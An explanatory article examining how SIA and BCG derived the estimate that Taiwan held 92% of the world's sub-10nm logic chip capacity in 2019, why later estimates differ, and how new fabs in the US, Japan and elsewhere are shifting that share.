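# The SIA and BCG estimate that Taiwan held 92% of the world's sub-10nm logic chip capacity

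## What does the 92% figure measure, and how was it derived?

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Taiwan held 92% of the world's capacity to make logic chips on technologies labelled below 10 nanometers, and that South Korea held the other 8%. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade body, and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) released the estimate on 1 April 2021. Two BCG partners and two SIA staff wrote the report. Smartphones, data centers and AI systems run on these chips, so a stoppage in Taiwan would affect much more than the chip industry. Writers on the risk of war over the island, on chip subsidies and on the supply of computing power for AI have since used the 92% figure as a starting point.

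### Chips, fabs and nodes

A chip is a set of tiny electronic circuits built up in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Varas and colleagues sort chips into three groups. Logic chips process data, and they brought in 42% of the industry's revenue in 2019. They include the central processors (CPUs) of computers, graphics processors (GPUs) and the accelerators that run AI models. Memory chips, which store data, brought in 26%. The third group, which they call "discrete, analog, and other", includes sensors, voltage regulators and radio components.

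A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers. Production takes 400 to 1,400 steps and usually about twelve weeks, or up to twenty for advanced processes. One wafer may hold a hundred large processors or several hundred thousand small, simple chips, so wafer counts are a poor measure of how many chips are made and an even poorer measure of their value.

Engineers describe a fab's technology by its node, such as 28nm, 10nm or 7nm. The number once referred to the size of the transistor gate, but Varas and colleagues note that it now labels a generation of manufacturing technology. A lower number generally means more transistors in the same area. "Below 10 nanometers" therefore refers to the node's label, not to the measured size of anything on the chip.

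The 92% figure measures installed capacity. The usual unit is wafer starts per month, which the OECD defines in *The chip landscape* (December 2025) as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, based its study on much the same data as BCG. A half-idle fab has the same installed capacity as a fully used one. The unit also doesn't account for how many chips on each wafer work.

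Many chip companies own no fabs and pay a foundry to make the chips they design. In 2021 only three companies could make logic chips at 10nm or below: TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry; Samsung of South Korea; and Intel of the United States.

### From a list of fabs to a percentage

The underlying data came from SEMI, a global industry association. Its *World Fab Watch*, sold as a spreadsheet, lists the location, wafer size, capacity and technology of more than 1,500 fabs, research lines and pilot lines. SEMI compiles it from company announcements and industry contacts, then fills the gaps with modelled figures that it calls "best educated estimates".

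BCG took the 2019 entries from SEMI's database and sorted the capacity by type of chip and by node. Because fabs use wafers of different diameters, it converted everything to 8-inch equivalents. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so a 12-inch wafer, the size that advanced fabs use, counts as (12 ÷ 8)² = 2.25 wafers. BCG then assigned each fab's capacity to the place where the fab stands. A note in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the slides for a webinar five days after the release, states this rule: location of the facility for manufacturing, location of the company's headquarters for design and equipment. A TSMC fab in China adds to China's share and a Samsung fab in Texas adds to that of the US. The last step is a division:

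Taiwan's share = sub-10nm logic capacity of fabs in Taiwan ÷ sub-10nm logic capacity of all fabs

Varas and colleagues present the results in two charts. One shows world capacity for all chip types by node, with 2% below 10nm, 37% at 10 to 22nm (mostly memory), and 38% at 100nm or above. The other shows regional shares, which the table below summarizes.

| Type of chip, 2019 | Share of world capacity | Taiwan | South Korea | US | Mainland China | All others |
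|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, below 10nm | 2% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logic, 10–22nm | 8% | 28% | 5% | 43% | 3% | 21% |
| Logic, 28–45nm | 9% | 47% | 6% | 6% | 19% | 22% |
| Logic, above 45nm | 22% | 31% | 10% | 9% | 23% | 26% |
| Memory | 33% | 11% | 44% | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| Discrete, analog, other | 26% | 3% | 5% | 19% | 17% | 56% |
| Total | 100% | 20% | 19% | 13% | 16% | 32% |

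The rows are consistent with the totals. Multiplying Taiwan's share in each row by that row's share of world capacity and adding the products gives 19.5%, which rounds to the 20% in the last line. The same calculation for the US gives 12.5%, which probably explains why the report has 13% and the webinar slides have 12%.

That check shows only that the table is consistent with itself. Varas and colleagues did not publish the list of fabs behind it, the number of wafers in any cell, or a margin of error, so a reader cannot redo the division without buying the database and guessing how BCG sorted its entries. BCG's slides carry a disclaimer that it had not independently verified the data and assumptions it used. Much of the disclaimer is boilerplate that appears on BCG's work for any client, but it means BCG relied on SEMI's entries being accurate.

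SEMI lists one feature size per fab, often the smallest the fab can manage, and the OECD concludes that such data tend to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes. A fab that ran a 7nm line beside an older one could be counted as all 7nm. The OECD also compared SEMI's 2025 entries for Samsung's foundry business with Samsung's website. The website listed processes missing from SEMI's data, including 4, 5, 7 and 14nm, while SEMI listed 9 and 11nm processes that the website did not. These findings concern a later edition of SEMI's data, and similar errors could have raised or lowered Taiwan's 2019 share, because they can inflate both Taiwan's capacity and the world total. The OECD declines to put confidence intervals on its own figures because the inputs are informed guesses, not observations. The same applies to the 92%. The "~90%" in the headline of BCG's webinar slide better reflects how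 precise the data are.

### A large share of a small category

Sub-10nm logic was about 2% of the world's wafer capacity in 2019, so Taiwan's 92% share of it was about 1.8% of all wafer capacity (0.92 × 2%), or between 1.4% and 2.3% allowing for rounding in the 2%. Taiwan had 20% of capacity for all chips, so the claim that it makes 92% of the world's chips overstates its share by a factor of more than four. The market research firm IC Insights put Taiwan's share of total capacity at about 22% in December 2019, according to Design & Reuse's *Taiwan Edges South Korea as Largest Base for IC Wafer Capacity*. For logic chips of every node, the table's figures work out to roughly 37%, which Varas and colleagues give as 40% in their text.

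But a small share of wafers can account for a large share of value. Varas and colleagues estimate that advanced logic chips made up 34% of US chip consumption in 2019, measured in dollars. They define that group by product (such as CPUs, GPUs and phone processors), so it includes chips from older nodes and doesn't match the group behind the 2% figure. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much wafer counts understate these fabs' contribution.

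The category contains so few fabs that how one of them is classified can shift Taiwan's share by many points. The previous report by Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), puts world capacity in 2020 at 19 million wafers a month. Two percent of that is 380,000 8-inch wafers, or about 170,000 12-inch ones, of which Taiwan would have some 155,000 and South Korea about 13,500. The 2020 report describes a typical new advanced logic fab as one that can start 35,000 12-inch wafers a month. South Korea's entire 8% was therefore less than half of one such fab, and a single new fab of that size outside Taiwan would have cut Taiwan's share from 92% to about 76%. The inputs are rounded and a year apart, so these exact figures are unreliable, but they show how sensitive the share is to a single fab.

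### "Currently", and below what?

The use of the present tense has caused trouble for later users of the figure. Varas and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all of the most advanced capacity "is currently located" in Taiwan and South Korea, but the chart behind the sentence is for 2019. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) repeated "currently" in written comments to the US Commerce Department four days after the report's release. Neither text notes beside the claim that the data were more than a year old. That gap was modest in 2021 but no longer is, and *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Singh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024), from the same two organisations, puts the share at 69% for 2022.

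Later in 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2021 SIA State of the Industry Report* (2021) gave the correct year but referred to production instead of capacity. It says that in 2019 all logic chips below 10nm "were produced overseas". The switch doesn't affect that claim, since a country with no capacity produces nothing. But it would be a mistake to treat 92% as Taiwan's share of output, which also depends on how busy the fabs in each country were, and the capacity data don't measure that.

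The second feature is the threshold, which the report words in several ways. The summary and the chart of regional shares use "below 10 nanometers", but the report uses "10 nanometers or below" for the nodes that only three companies can manufacture and for those in which Taiwan leads. Elsewhere it places all capacity "at 7 nanometers and below" in East Asia and mainland China, and "almost all" capacity at the 5nm and 7nm nodes in Taiwan. One chart mistakenly labels mature logic as 10nm or less, while the webinar slides label it as 10nm or more. The summary and the Semiconductor Industry Association's web page for the report also omit the word "logic", but this changes little because all the capacity below 10nm was for logic.

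The category "10 or below" includes American fabs because Intel made chips on a process it called 10nm, but "below 10" excludes them. The US can therefore have one of the three companies capable of making chips at 10nm or below and still have a share of zero in capacity below 10nm.

The figure depends heavily on whether 10nm itself is counted. A 2020 report by the same four authors put Taiwan at 47% of world capacity "in the leading and advanced nodes (10 nanometers or below)" and the US at 28%. Less than seven months later, the figures were 92% and zero. New factories could not have changed the shares that much in that time, and the dates of the data were close. The shares changed because the 2020 report included 10nm and the later one excluded it.

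But removing American capacity does not fully account for the jump. Without the 28 US points, Taiwan's share rises to 47 ÷ 72, or 65%. Reaching 92% also requires dropping most of the remaining 25 points, which lay in neither Taiwan nor the US. If all of Taiwan's 47 points were below 10nm, only about 4 points elsewhere could have been below 10nm too. That is possible if most of the other capacity was at exactly 10nm, but Varas and colleagues do not reconcile the two estimates in the 2021 report, and BCG may also have changed other things in its sorting.

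The 2020 report gives more detail on which fabs count. According to its notes, the chart of world capacity by country excludes capacity of under 5,000 wafers a month and wafers smaller than 8 inches, and the US figure covers every fab on US territory, whoever owns it. The 2021 report also counts capacity by location but doesn't mention a minimum size. If the cutoff still applied, it would have excluded small research and pilot lines, and "0%" for the US would mean no commercial-scale capacity, which is a slightly weaker claim than no capacity at all.

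### What the authors wanted the figure for

SIA represents companies that account for 98% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, some of which stood to receive the subsidies it was seeking. The CHIPS for America Act, which Congress enacted in January 2021, called for incentives to build fabs in the US but did not fund them. Just Auto reported that SIA was pressing for the funds when the report appeared in April. SIA's case for the funding included the 92% figure and a scenario in which Taiwan's foundries stop production for a year.

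The request was for a federal programme of $20 billion to $50 billion. Varas and colleagues estimated that at the upper end, companies would build 19 fabs in the US over ten years, about double the number expected without the programme. For advanced logic, the aim was only to cover what the US needed by 2030 for defense, telecom networks, essential data centers and other critical infrastructure. That would take two or three new fabs, each starting 20,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. In 2019 those uses accounted for about a quarter of US consumption of advanced logic chips.

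SIA and BCG were just as firm in rejecting full US self-sufficiency. The US would need more than $400 billion in government incentives and over $1 trillion in total spending across ten years to produce every chip it consumes. SIA's members sell worldwide and buy from most of the world, so arguing for self-sufficiency would have worked against them. SIA and BCG needed a weakness serious enough to justify public money and limited enough that a few fabs could fix it, and sub-10nm logic fits that description very well.

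None of this makes the number false. It comes from a database that the OECD also relies on, and SIA had no obvious way to skew SEMI's entries. But SIA and BCG did choose the category, and they changed it between their two reports. The 2020 report cited the US share of 28% at "10 nanometers or below" as evidence that the US had not lost the technical ability to make advanced chips, only the economic reasons to do so at home. The 2021 report counted only chips below 10nm and cited the US share of zero as a strategic gap. The 2020 report also modelled what a $50 billion incentive programme would achieve but said that it offered no policy recommendations. The 2021 report took up that result and argued for federal incentives.

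## Why do other estimates of Taiwan's share differ?

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from about 60% to 92%. Most are compatible because they cover different nodes, years and kinds of fab. The two from SIA and BCG are harder to reconcile, because they cover the same node range but put Taiwan at 92% for 2019 and 69% for 2022.

*Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts only foundry capacity at 5nm, the leading edge in 2021, rather than all logic capacity below 10nm. On that basis, Taiwan had roughly 85% of world capacity and South Korea had the other 15%.

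TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, counts foundry capacity at 16nm and below, which includes a good deal of older technology. It put Taiwan's share at 61% for 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *Localization of Chip Manufacturing Rising* (2022). For 2023 it put Taiwan at 68%, the US at 12%, South Korea at 11% and China at 8%, as Semiconductor Digest reported. The 2022 figure was a forecast made in April of that year, so the seven-point rise may partly reflect a revision.

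TrendForce's 61% is based on where fabs are located, as in the SIA and BCG reports, rather than on which companies own them. TrendForce referred to "Taiwan's local foundry capacity" and expected the share to fall to about 58% by 2025 as Taiwanese foundries expanded abroad. That expansion would not reduce a share counted by company.

People often confuse these estimates with TSMC's share of foundry revenue, which was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That share covers one company's sales at every node, wherever its fabs are.

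| Share | Nodes | Period | Basis of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 92% | Logic below 10nm | 2019 | Capacity by fab location, all owners | Varas and colleagues |
| Taiwan, 69% | Logic below 10nm | 2022 | Capacity by fab location, all owners, without small or research fabs | Singh and colleagues |
| Taiwan, about 85% | Logic at 5nm | 2021 | Foundry capacity by location | Hunt |
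| Taiwan, about 61% | 16nm and below | 2022 | Foundry capacity by location | TechPowerUp |
| Taiwan, 68% | 16/14nm and below | 2023 | Foundry capacity by location | Semiconductor Digest |
| TSMC, 72.5% | All nodes | Second quarter of 2026 | Foundry revenue by company | TrendForce |

### Intel and the line at 10nm

The definition of "advanced" differs in almost every row. SIA's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* uses "leading-edge" for 5nm or smaller, following the US Commerce Department, and "advanced logic" for anything below 10nm. TrendForce calls 16nm advanced.

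A cutoff at 10nm affects Intel most, because its 10nm process fell into the 10–22nm group alongside technology several years older. Intel gave the process a density of about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, while outside estimates for TSMC's first 7nm process are a little over 90 million. These are peak densities for one kind of circuit, and real chips are less dense. Still, putting the two processes in different classes is hard to justify by density.

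Intel evidently agreed, because in 2021 it renamed the latest version of its 10nm process "Intel 7", which brought the label into line with its competitors'. The new name doesn't seem to have changed how BCG classified Intel's lines, though. Singh and colleagues still show the US at 0% below 10nm in 2022, so they must have counted those lines as 10nm or above.

How much does this matter for the 92%? The chart of regional shares in the 2021 report allows a rough test. Logic at 10–22nm was 8% of world wafer capacity in 2019, and the US had 43% of it, or about 3.4% of world capacity. Suppose that a tenth of this American capacity had counted as below 10nm:

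- Capacity moved: 0.1 × 43% × 8% = 0.34% of world capacity
- New total below 10nm: 2% + 0.34% = 2.34%
- Taiwan's capacity, unchanged: 92% × 2% = 1.84%
- Taiwan's new share: 1.84 ÷ 2.34 = 79%

This is an illustration. The tenth is an assumption, and because the 2% is rounded, the result could lie anywhere between 75% and 81%.

A tenth may well be too low. In their 2020 report, which included 10nm, SIA and BCG gave the US 28% and Taiwan 47%. If those proportions also held for the data behind the 2021 report, American capacity at 10nm was at least 1.1% of the world total, or about a third of the US 10–22nm group. If one American company relabeled all of that capacity as sub-10nm, Taiwan's share would fall from 92% to 59% without a change in any fab.

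There is a case for SIA and BCG's cutoff, which leaves out Intel. Intel used its 10nm lines for its own processors, and a company that had designed a chip for TSMC's 7nm process couldn't simply have it made at Intel. Hunt makes the general point that fabs at Intel, Samsung and TSMC cannot replace one another at short notice. It is reasonable to leave Intel out when arguing about who could replace TSMC, but less reasonable to treat its exclusion as evidence that the US had no comparable technology.

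### The fall from 92% to 69%

Singh and colleagues put South Korea's share at 31% in 2022, up from 8% in 2019, and the share of every country other than Taiwan and South Korea at zero. All of Taiwan's lost share went to South Korea, where Samsung was the only maker of such chips. TSMC's Arizona fabs made nothing in 2022, so they can't explain the change.

Taiwan's capacity may have grown even though its share fell. If world capacity below 10nm doubled from 100 units in 2019 to 200 in 2022, Taiwan's rose by 50%, from 92 units to 138, and South Korea's rose from 8 units to 62, nearly eight times its 2019 level. The doubling is an assumption, because the 2024 report, unlike the 2021 one, doesn't give each category's share of world capacity. Even with no growth in the world total, South Korea's capacity would have almost quadrupled, while Taiwan's would have shrunk by a quarter. For Taiwan's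 capacity to stay the same, the world total had to grow by a third and South Korea's capacity had to grow fivefold.

Samsung did expand. In February 2020 it began mass production at V1, a line in Hwaseong for chips at 7nm and below, and said its capacity at those nodes would triple by the end of the year. It then added a 5nm line at Pyeongtaek. An analysis on SEMI's website reports that Samsung raised its capital spending by 45% in 2020 and put most of the money into several new lines at Pyeongtaek. That figure includes memory, Samsung's largest chip business, so it doesn't show how much logic capacity the company added.

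Growth alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. Based on the rough wafer counts behind the 2019 share, South Korea started with capacity for about 13,500 12-inch wafers a month. In the doubling scenario, it would have reached about 105,000, an increase equal to more than two and a half standard advanced fabs. Varas and colleagues put the cost of one state-of-the-art logic fab at about $20 billion, so the expansion would have cost more than $50 billion in three years. Samsung planned to spend a total of $6 billion on V1 by the end of 2020. The scenario is crude, however, and converting older lines costs less than building new ones.

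Part of the difference could come from changes in how chips were sorted into size groups. The most likely case is Samsung's 8nm process, which Samsung developed from its 10nm process but which counts as sub-10nm by its label. In 2019 South Korea had 5% of the capacity in the 10–22nm group. That was 0.4% of world capacity, more than twice what South Korea had below 10nm. If all of it had been moved to the sub-10nm group, Taiwan's share of that group would have dropped from 92% to 77% without any new fabs. It can't all have moved, since South Korea still had 4% of the 10–22nm group in 2022. But the sub-10nm group was so small that moving even part of it would have lowered Taiwan's share considerably.

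Hunt's estimate suggests the same thing. If South Korea had only 15% of capacity at 5nm in 2021, and a similar share a year later, it must have had more than 31% of the remaining sub-10nm capacity to reach 31% overall. So much Korean capacity was most likely at 8nm, because TSMC had a very large 7nm business. This is only a hint, because the two estimates come from different analysts and different years.

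The 10–22nm figures also changed strangely between the two reports. Taiwan's share rose from 28% to 40%, while the US share fell from 43% to 28%. New fabs might explain this, but so might a decision to reclassify some Taiwanese lines from 7nm to 10nm or above. That reclassification would also have helped to lower Taiwan's share below 10nm.

The counting rules in the 2024 report don't explain why it puts Taiwan's share at 69% rather than 92%. The report keeps the 2020 report's limits (wafers of at least 8 inches, at least 5,000 wafer starts a month), leaves out research fabs, and sets a probability threshold of 50%, which presumably matters mainly for planned fabs. Rules like these can only remove capacity. Even if the 2021 report applied none of them, they would have had to remove about four-fifths of Taiwan's capacity to lower its share from 92% to 69%. TSMC's advanced fabs are among the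 largest in the world, so the rules could not have excluded that much.

The 2021 chart uses only SEMI's database, while the 2024 chart lists SEMI and the US Department of Commerce as sources. Singh and colleagues don't say what the Commerce Department supplied, or whether it affected this row.

The later report doesn't explain the drop from 92% to 69%, or even mention the 92%, although it opens by recalling other findings from 2021. It also cites another publication's figure of "over 70%" for Taiwan's share of manufacturing below 10nm, without reconciling it with its own 69%. Most likely, Samsung grew quickly and BCG or SEMI also classified some fabs differently. Without the fab list, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the 23-point drop, so the drop is poor evidence of how fast the industry was spreading out.

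Many writers have not noticed the discrepancy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, gave Taiwan 92% of capacity for "the most complex logic chips" and in the next sentence gave the US zero "in 2022". SIA and BCG had already published an estimate of 69% for Taiwan in 2022.

### Foundries and everyone else

The TrendForce and CSET estimates leave out fabs that make chips only for their owner. This made no difference at 5nm in 2021, because Intel made no chips at that node, but it makes a large difference at 16nm and below. The OECD counts logic capacity below 20nm in all fabs, and in September 2025 it found capacity for 1.55 million 8-inch wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the US and 0.39 million in China. US capacity was more than half of Taiwan's in that count, compared with less than a fifth in TrendForce's foundry count for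 2023.

Some of that gap comes from the later date and the slightly wider range of nodes, but Intel's own fabs probably explain most of it. The three totals also imply that Taiwan would have 56% if no other country had any such capacity. South Korea has a good deal, so Taiwan's share must be lower.

Which count is better depends on the question. A foundry's capacity is open to any company with a design, as the OECD notes, while an in-house fab serves only its owner. A foundry count is therefore better for working out where Nvidia or Apple could have chips made. An estimate of how many modern processors the world could still produce without Taiwan should also include in-house fabs, because one of the largest processor makers uses them.

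### Capacity, output, chips and revenue

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* reported the 69% of capacity as a share of what Taiwan "produced" in 2022. If, to use invented numbers, Taiwan's fabs had run at 95% of capacity that year and South Korea's at 60%, Taiwan's 69% of capacity would have processed 78% of the wafers.

The number of working chips also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function, and on chip size. If yields in the same example were 80% in Taiwan and 50% in South Korea, and the chips were the same size, Taiwan's share of working chips would be 85%. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which is room for at most 700 chips of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, or 88 chips of 800 square millimetres, the size of a large AI accelerator. A fab that switched from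 phone processors to AI accelerators would therefore make far fewer chips with the same capacity.

Revenue depends on price as well as output. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, but its revenue rose by 2% to $33.72 billion because demand for its 3nm process pushed up the average price. TSMC's share of revenue can therefore rise while its share of output falls. A 3nm wafer sells for many times the price of one made with an old process, and both count toward the total, so the 72.5% figure is weak evidence of where the world's capacity is.

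The 72.5% is TSMC's share of foundry revenue, not Taiwan's. TrendForce lists three other Taiwanese companies among the ten largest foundries: UMC with 3.9% of the market, and VIS and PSMC with about 0.8% each, going by their revenue. With TSMC, they come to 78%. The ranking also includes Samsung, which sells its own chips as well, in second place with 5.9%. The 72.5% is therefore not a share of the "pure-play" foundry business, meaning companies that only make chips for others, although Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) described it that way.

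### Location and ownership

Counting capacity by company rather than by location can reverse the ranking of countries. IC Insights' *Taiwan Maintains Edge as Largest Base for IC Wafer Capacity* (2021) assigns each fab to the place where it stands. It gives Taiwan 21.4% of the world's wafer capacity for all types of chip at the end of 2020, and South Korea 20.4%. A year later, according to the analysis on SEMI's website, Samsung alone owned 19% of world capacity, 44% more than TSMC, which puts TSMC's share at about 13%. Much of Taiwan's capacity belongs to other companies, including the American memory maker Micron.

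Counting by fab location or by company made no difference below 10nm in 2019 or 2022, because TSMC's fabs for those nodes were all in Taiwan and Samsung's were all in South Korea. It did matter at 16nm, because TSMC also makes those chips in Nanjing. An estimate by location counts the Nanjing wafers toward China, while an estimate by company counts the revenue from them toward TSMC's share. TechPowerUp's summary of TrendForce's figures for all nodes includes both kinds of estimate, giving Taiwan 64% of the foundry market and 48% of foundry capacity.

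## How has Taiwan's share changed as fabs opened elsewhere?

In 2022 every sub-10nm logic fab that SIA and BCG counted was in Taiwan or South Korea. By December 2026 companies were also making such chips in the US, Ireland and mainland China. Taiwan's share is probably lower than in 2019, though nobody seems to have published a 2026 figure comparable with the 92%. Much of the capacity announced for other countries doesn't exist yet, and TSMC has added a great deal in Taiwan.

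### The new fabs

The first four fabs in this table are in volume production. The dates for the others are the companies' targets.

| Site | Node | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ireland | Intel 4 and Intel 3 | Since September 2023 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4nm | Since late 2024 |
| Intel, Arizona | Intel 18A (2nm class) | Since late 2025 |
| SMIC, Shanghai | 7nm class | Since 2022 or earlier |
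| Samsung, Texas | 2nm | Start of operations planned for 2026 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2nm | Planned for 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3nm | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2nm and A16 | Planned by the end of the decade |

SMIC, China's largest foundry, was selling a 7nm-class chip by 2022, when the analysis firm TechInsights found one in a bitcoin-mining machine. SIA and BCG still put mainland China's share at 0% for that year, perhaps because SMIC's production line was too small to count.

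Samsung planned to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024. By April 2024, when the US government offered the company up to $6.4 billion in subsidies, Samsung had moved the target to 2026. In July 2025 Tesla ordered $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung, to be made at Taylor. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy government backing, has run a pilot line in Hokkaido since April 2025.

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in 2024 but isn't in the table because its most advanced process is 12nm. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* that TSMC now wants to add 3nm or 2nm capacity in Japan too.

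When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Companies rarely publish the capacity of a single site, but Apple's purchases allow a rough check. The fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each chip measured 100 square millimetres, a wafer would hold at most 700 of them, and Apple would need at least 143,000 wafers a year, or about 12,000 a month. Apple Watch chips are smaller, which lowers this estimate, while faulty chips raise it. The estimate is consistent with a fab of roughly the planned size that also has other customers.

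### One Arizona fab in production, many more planned

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in July 2026. The last $100 billion followed a trade deal that the US and Taiwan announced in January. The enlarged plan has 12 facilities, including packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* states that the new money will pay for four more fabs at 2nm or better. On its own website, TSMC mentions only "several more" fabs and some packaging plants.

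At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the total was $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters afterwards that the figure was still $265 billion.

Only the first of TSMC's Arizona fabs makes chips so far. TSMC finished the building for the second in 2025 and planned to start moving equipment into it in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). It moved the start of production there forward from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). The third fab should receive its equipment in September 2027, and TSMC had begun preparing the site of the fourth by July 2026.

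The fifth fab has no production date. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would reach volume production in about 2030.

### What TSMC has added in Taiwan

정, citing Taiwan's United Daily News, reports the expansion plans that TSMC has shared with its suppliers. TSMC had 3nm capacity of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and plans to have 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. It plans to have 2nm capacity of 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027. TSMC has no 3nm or 2nm production abroad in 2026, so the combined 270,000 planned for the end of that year is all in Taiwan. The planned 3nm increase in 2026 alone, 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, is at least two and a half times the planned capacity of the one TSMC fab running in Arizona.

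Some of that increase comes from converting 5nm equipment. Conversion doesn't add to Taiwan's sub-10nm capacity, because 5nm is already below 10nm, and it may reduce that capacity, since newer processes usually need more steps per wafer. New fabs do add capacity, and TSMC plans to start production at another 3nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

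Foundry capacity is forecast to grow faster in the US than in Taiwan, but Taiwan would still add more because it starts with far more. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports that the research firm IDC expects capacity for all nodes to grow by 2.8% a year in Taiwan and 8.4% a year in the US between 2025 and 2029, or 12% and 38% over the four years. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) puts Taiwan's share of the world's foundry capacity in 2024 at about 44% and the US share at 6%. Growing from those shares at IDC's rates, Taiwan would add capacity equal to about 5% of the 2024 world total and the US a little over 2%.

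### The split in 2026

None of the recent estimates measures the same thing as the 92% figure, which is Taiwan's share of the world's sub-10nm logic chip capacity. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, summarizes SIA's latest industry report and counts more than $770 billion of announced investment across 160 US projects, but gives no regional shares of capacity.

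TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had nearly 80% of foundry capacity at 7nm and newer in 2023, Semiconductor Digest reported. This is the closest match to the sub-10nm range that the SIA and BCG used, but it excludes in-house fabs and predates most of the new fabs outside Taiwan.

TrendForce put Taiwan's share of foundry capacity at 16nm and below at 66% in 2024. In late 2025, it forecast a share of about 55% for 2030. If both figures cover the same node range and the decline is steady, Taiwan's share in 2026 is about 62%.

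A count that includes in-house fabs gives Taiwan a much lower share. The OECD lists 48 fabs for logic below 20nm in September 2025, averaging 72,000 8-inch wafers a month each, or about 3.46 million in total. Taiwan's 1.55 million is 45% of that. Plans known at the time would add 0.62 million in the US, 0.47 million in Taiwan and 0.52 million in four other economies. If all the planned capacity opened, Taiwan's share would fall to about 40%.

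The published capacities don't allow an estimate for everything below 10nm, because figures for 5nm and 7nm are missing. At 3nm and newer, they allow a rough bracket. Taiwan should have 270,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, so its share depends on what everyone else has:

- For a share of 92%, everyone else together would have about 23,000 wafers a month.
- For a share of 69%, everyone else would have about 121,000.

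The smaller number is less than one standard advanced fab, which seems too little to cover Intel's lines in Ireland and Arizona as well as Samsung's in South Korea. The larger number is three and a half standard fabs, all making 3nm or better, which seems like a lot for two companies that have struggled to win outside customers. Taiwan's share at these nodes is therefore probably between 69% and 92%, though this estimate relies on a press report of TSMC's plans and a guess about its rivals.

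### The forecast for 2032

Singh and colleagues forecast in May 2024 that Taiwan would have 47% of sub-10nm logic capacity by 2032, the US 28%, South Korea 9% and mainland China 2%. Europe and Japan together would have about 12%.

The SIA and BCG first forecast capital spending by type of chip and by the region where the investing companies have their headquarters. They then allocated that spending to the places where companies planned to build, based on the pattern in more than 100 fabs announced up to 15 March 2024, and added the resulting capacity to what already existed. The 2032 shares therefore assume that companies would build roughly where they had said they would.

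Taiwan's capacity could grow a lot even as its share falls from 69% to 47%, as it could during the earlier drop from 92% to 69%. If world capacity grows by a factor of 1.47 (69 ÷ 47), Taiwan's capacity stays the same, and if world capacity grows by more than that, Taiwan's grows too. Singh and colleagues don't give a growth rate for sub-10nm logic, so the table below uses three possible rates. It sets world capacity in 2022 at 100 units, of which Taiwan had 69 and South Korea 31.

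| World capacity in 2032 | Taiwan | US | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 69 | 41 | 13 |
| 208 | 98 | 58 | 19 |
| 344 | 162 | 96 | 31 |

The middle row uses the 108% growth that Singh and colleagues expect for chips of all types. Taiwan's capacity would rise by 42%, but South Korea's would fall by 40%. That fall is hard to believe, because Samsung was building new fabs in South Korea, and Singh and colleagues expect every major region's total capacity to grow by more than 80%. For South Korea to keep its sub-10nm capacity, the world total would have to reach 344 units, and Taiwan's capacity would then more than double. So either the forecast assumes very fast growth, or the 31% for South Korea in 2022 was too high.

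Several of the plans behind the forecast have since changed. Singh and colleagues list a large Intel fab in Magdeburg, Germany, among Europe's main investments, but Intel postponed it in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. TSMC's joint fab in Dresden can't replace that sub-10nm capacity, because its processes are 12nm and older. That leaves Intel's site in Ireland as Europe's only significant source of sub-10nm logic. Intel has also delayed the planned opening of its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031.

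TSMC's plans for Arizona, by contrast, have grown. In March 2024 it was planning two fabs there for $40 billion, and it announced a third in April. Its current plan of $265 billion is equal to 41% of the $646 billion that Singh and colleagues expected all companies to spend on US fabs between 2024 and 2032, although TSMC may spend some of its money after 2032.

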